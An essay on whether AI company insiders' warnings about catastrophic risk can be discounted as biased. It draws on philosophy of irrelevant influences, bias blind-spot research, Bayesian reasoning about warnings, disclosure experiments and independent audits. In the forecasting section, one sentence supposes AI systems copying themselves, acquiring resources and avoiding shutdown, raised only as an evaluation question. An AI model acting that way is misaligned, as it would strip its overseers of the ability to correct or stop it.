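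According to *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, philosophers disagree about whether learning that something irrelevant influenced a belief is ever a reason to give it up. The best-known example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He was disturbed that he might hold his view because of where he had studied.

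Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, proposes that in such cases you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the belief itself or on your arguments for it. In her main example, you take part in an experiment, read data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters later write that half the participants had watched a video with hidden cues that made them find the data compelling, but they can't tell you which half you were in.

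You have learned that there is a 50% chance that hidden cues influenced you. You can't sensibly reply that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the half that wasn't influenced. The experimenters could in principle have been influenced too, but they have no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

Anyone might be vain, so the mere possibility that an AI insider is vain is like the experimenters' position. A finding that half of all insiders raised their estimates of the danger when they became prominent, without learning anything new, would be like the letter to the participants, but nobody has such a finding. There is evidence that engineers overrate their skill and that machine learning researchers overrate their papers' chances of acceptance, but it doesn't cover their estimates of AI risk.

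Cohen's worry applies more directly. A hypothetical researcher has offers from two AI companies that she considers equally good places to learn about the technology, and she picks the one closer to her sister. Five years later, nearly everyone she works with thinks extinction is a serious possibility, and nearly everyone at the other company thinks it is nonsense, though both groups have read the same papers. By Vavova's rule, she should become less confident. The split suggests that people's workplaces have swayed their beliefs, and at least one group must be wrong. Since she considered the companies equally good places to learn, she has good reason to think the mistake could be her own group's. If her company had let its staff study how its strongest systems behave and the other company had not, the mistake would more probably be the other group's, and she could keep her view.

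The rule leaves open whether people should raise or lower their estimates. Suppose the researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks it equally likely that bias has doubled her estimate, halved it, or left it unchanged. Without the bias she would have said 10%, 40% or 20%, which averages about 23%. So she should be less sure of her figure but has no reason to lower it. To justify a discount, a critic must show that insiders lean towards alarm, and the evidence from other industries mostly shows people with a stake leaning towards reassurance.

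According to Vavova, White thinks these worries matter only because they point to disagreement. If he is right, an insider's shares matter less than whether equally well-informed people without shares disagree with her. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed an entire population, its members would have good reason to doubt their beliefs even though nobody disagreed. That reply seems right, and it matters for AI because nearly all the people who know the strongest systems best work for the companies that own them. Even if they all agreed, their common stake would still be a reason for worry.

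### Why bias doesn't show that a belief is false

If the first two premises are true of some insider, and her fear of AI comes entirely from a wish to feel important, then her belief is not evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe. A critic who concludes from her motives that AI must be safe has gone further than the argument allows.

The argument also applies only to claims that people ask others to take on trust. An insider's motives matter a great deal if she says the risk is 10% and gives no reasons, but they hardly matter if she publishes the tests that frightened her, because other people can repeat them. Ball's complaint that nobody asked Hubinger how he had reached his number is therefore a better objection than Ball's theory about the myth of genius.

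An honest witness can also mislead people because of who chose her. Ballantyne notes that a sensible juror expects a lawyer to look for experts who favour the lawyer's side, and may discount what an expert says for that reason alone. Thousands of people research AI, so a television producer can find a frightening guest and a company can find a calm spokesperson, both of whom may be sincere and unbiased.

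### Seeing bias in other people

Critics of AI insiders have motives too. A columnist gains readers by challenging a famous company's claims. An academic who studies the present harms of AI competes for attention and grants with people who study the risk of human extinction. A computer scientist whose own approach lost out to language models may hope that these models disappoint. Ballantyne warns that when the accuser has similar motives, a charge of bias discredits both sides and leaves the accuser's own opinion no better justified.

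People who accuse others of bias are not well placed to notice their own. Pronin and colleagues asked 24 Stanford students to rate how prone they and the average American were to eight common biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. On average, the students gave themselves 5.3 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might reasonably think they are more careful than most people, so the researchers asked the next year's class to compare themselves with their own classmates. These students also rated themselves less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85. But they didn't claim to be better about procrastination or fear of public speaking, which are easy to notice in oneself.

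In a second study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better overall than other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness. After reading that 70% to 80% of people do this, they estimated how objective measures would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 said they had rated themselves too favorably, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

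In the third study, pairs of students took a bogus test of "social intelligence", and one student in each pair received a made-up high score and the other a made-up low score. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought better of the test than the low scorer did. The researchers asked the students in these 15 pairs to rate, from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. High scorers gave their partner 5.0 and themselves 3.7, while low scorers gave their partner 3.6 and themselves 3.4. Students were therefore much readier to suspect bias in someone who rejected an unflattering result than in someone who welcomed a flattering one. If that holds for AI, people will more easily notice denial in an engineer who disputes an alarming test of her own system than self-importance in one who believes it too readily. The evidence for this is weak, however,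 because it comes from only 15 pairs of students.

Pronin (2006) reviews further evidence that people have a blind spot about their own bias. Ballantyne explains that this is partly because people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, which usually doesn't reveal bias. A person may remember trying hard to be fair and take that as proof that they were. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has argued that he can discount some of his colleagues' disagreement because he knows himself better than many of them do, though he admits that saying so may make him sound like a bit of a jerk.

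Ballantyne compares someone in this position to a pilot at high altitude, where lack of oxygen can ruin her judgement while leaving her feeling clear-headed. She can't check her fuel calculations just by redoing them, so she needs an oxygen detector. Similarly, an insider can't rule out bias just by examining her conscience, and neither can the columnist who accuses her of it.

### What a warning is worth

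A listener can work out how much a warning should change their mind from how often the source would give it if it were true and how often if it were false. Suppose the listener starts with a 10% probability that AI is very dangerous, and a reliable source would warn 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, AI would be very dangerous in 100, and the source would warn in 90 of them. The source would also warn in 90 of the 900 cases where AI was not very dangerous. Half of the warnings would be true, so a warning should raise the listener's probability to 50%.

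In general, if *p* is the listener's starting probability, *t* the probability of a warning when the danger is real, and *f* the probability of a warning when it isn't, the probability after a warning is

*pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The table applies this to three other sources. All the numbers are invented.

| Source | Warns if AI is very dangerous | Warns if it isn't | Listener's probability after a warning | After no warning |
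|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 1% |
| Self-important | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Always warns | 1 | 1 | 10% | Never happens |
| Has a stake in silence | 0.3 | 0.02 | 63% | 7% |

Under the debunking argument, insiders belong in the third row, with people who would say the same thing whatever the facts. Even then, the listener's estimate goes back to 10%, not to zero. A warning from someone who is merely self-important still raises the estimate a little, because such people warn more often when the danger is real.

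A warning from someone with a stake in silence is stronger evidence than one from the reliable source, which is why a resignation that costs a researcher money is better evidence than an essay. This holds only if the stake suppresses false warnings more than true ones, as it would if people spoke against their own interests only when the evidence was strong. If the stake cut the rates of true and false warnings each by two-thirds, to 0.3 and about 0.033, a warning would be exactly as strong as the reliable source's and would raise the listener's probability to 50%. Silence from such a person is weak evidence in either case. In the table it lowers the probability only from 10% to 7%, whereas silence from the reliable source lowers it to 1%.

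Usually the listener doesn't know which kind of source she is dealing with. Suppose she thinks an insider is equally likely to be reliable or self-important. His warning should leave her estimate of the risk at 22%, below the 32% midpoint between 50% for a reliable source and 14% for a self-important one. Self-important people warn more often, so the warning is some evidence that he is one of them, and it lowers the chance that he is reliable from 50% to 22%.

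Several warnings can add up even if each is weak. If ten self-important sources formed their opinions separately and all warned, the probability would rise from 10% to about 86%. If all ten worked in the same building, read the same reports and wanted the same thing to be true, their warnings together might be worth little more than one, and the probability would rise only to about 14%. The 1,100 signatures on the July letter are somewhere between these extremes, but it is hard to say where.

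No one has measured these rates for AI insiders, so people can reach different answers by assuming different rates. They should still be arguing about the rates, because the size of the discount depends on how often insiders would warn of danger if AI were safe. A critic who proves that insiders enjoy feeling important has not yet shown anything about how often that would happen.

### The claim to live at the most influential time

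The calculation also depends heavily on the listener's starting estimate of 10%. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued, in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), that we should start out very sceptical that ours is the most influential time in history. He calls a time influential if a person can do a great deal of good by using a given amount of money or effort then, rather than saving it for later generations. If civilisation lasts a million centuries, and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that ours is the most influential is one in a million. MacAskill also observes that people's influence has tended to grow with their knowledge. If that continues, people in later centuries will have more influence than we do.

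The argument is in a sense about self-importance, but it doesn't assume that anyone is vain, and it shows why vanity matters more for some claims than for others. The chance of being dealt any particular 13-card hand is about one in 635 billion, yet we believe a player who reads out an ordinary hand. If he says he has all 13 spades, we are right to hesitate. If even one player in a million would lie about that, false reports would outnumber true ones by about 635,000 to one. Claiming to live at the decisive moment of history is more like claiming 13 spades, because people have reasons to like the idea and earlier generations have often believed it of their own time.

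MacAskill's critics reply that some centuries are more likely to be influential than others. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argued that early centuries should get more weight because some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity destroys itself, there are no later centuries to be influential, and if it becomes secure, later people have less left to decide. Under one simple rule, if something has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1 in *n* + 2. There have been about 100 centuries since agriculture began, so the rule gives a chance of roughly 1%. A warning from the reliable source would then raise the probability to about 8%. Starting from one in a million, the same warning would raise it to about nine in a million. The starting probability can therefore matter far more than any suspicion about the person giving the warning.

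Our time is also unusual for reasons that don't depend on forecasts about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, calculated in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, there would have to be several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. The present rate of growth must therefore belong to a short and unusual period. That makes it less surprising that something momentous might happen soon, although it doesn't show that this century matters more than any other.

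AI can also be very dangerous even if MacAskill is right. A 10% chance of catastrophe this century is compatible with a greater danger or opportunity in a later one, and MacAskill accepts that our time may be unusually influential without being the most influential. His argument is strongest against insiders who think everything depends on the next few years and on their own company. Billions of people are alive this century, but only a few thousand work at the leading AI companies, so the claim to be one of the people who will decide the future is far less likely to be true than the claim to be alive when they decide it.

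### Telling people about the stake

If listeners can't tell how biased an insider is, perhaps the insider should tell them what she stands to gain. Companies, journals and governments often require such disclosure. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested its effects in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. In one version, the person estimating learned that the adviser would profit from a high answer.

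| Arrangement | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser gains from accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their advice by another $4, so the estimates ended up slightly higher than if the conflict had not been disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that some felt entitled to do so because they had given fair warning.

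Later research is more encouraging. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it, since they could then announce that they had none. An AI company could use this finding by letting staff who assess the danger of its systems take cash instead of shares. Just announcing that its safety researchers own shares could leave the public worse informed, if those researchers behave like the advisers in the earlier coin-jar experiment. But estimating the value of coins in a jar is very different from professional research, and a researcher who exaggerates may have colleagues who know better.

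### Making opponents argue it out

People can try to correct their own bias by arguing against their first opinion. Ballantyne reports that this sometimes backfires, because people who struggle to think of objections conclude they were right. An opponent can supply those objections more easily. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI spend about eight weeks discussing their disagreement with 11 who were not. The worried participants were specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters with no career in AI to protect.

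*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that, over two months of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's final median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that debate will remove bias, but the debate did show that the two groups were much closer on the risk of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at about 30% and the worried group at about 40%. The sceptics mostly expected change to be slower and people to have more time to respond. That is hard to explain as simple denial, since someone who couldn't bear to think about a disaster would be unlikely to give it a 30% chance, although a disaster centuries away is easier to bear.

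The institute also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even this would have closed only a small part of the gap. The project had only 22 participants, so it can't show how other people would respond, and it had no comparison group that read the same material alone. The method seems more useful for finding out why people disagree than for getting them to agree.

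### Asking someone else to check

Ballantyne suggests recusal. A journal editor steps aside when a friend submits a paper, because she can't be sure she would judge it fairly and can't find out by introspection whether she would. At an AI company, staff with large shareholdings could stay out of the decision to release a system, but at most such companies this would exclude nearly everyone who understands the system. The obvious alternative is to use outside auditors.

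In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028, so there are no results yet. The Gujarat trial suggests that their accuracy will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether anyone repeats the auditors' measurements.

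Auditors can check some of the evidence behind insiders' estimates by repeating dangerous-capability tests, reading incident reports, and finding out whether a company followed its own safety rules. These checks could make both alarm and reassurance more believable. Suppose that auditing halved the self-important source's rate of false warnings, from 0.6 to 0.3, because the source had to produce evidence that others could check. A warning would then raise the listener's probability from 10% to 25%, instead of to 14%.

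Auditing a source with a stake in silence would help the listener most when the source reported no danger. If audits raised the probability that a company would disclose a real danger from 0.3 to 0.8, with a 0.05 probability of a false alarm, its warnings would be about as informative as before. But if the company reported no danger, the listener could lower her probability of danger from 10% to about 2%, instead of only to 7%. A company that is confident in its systems therefore has a selfish reason to want strict auditors, since its reassurances are very weak evidence without them.
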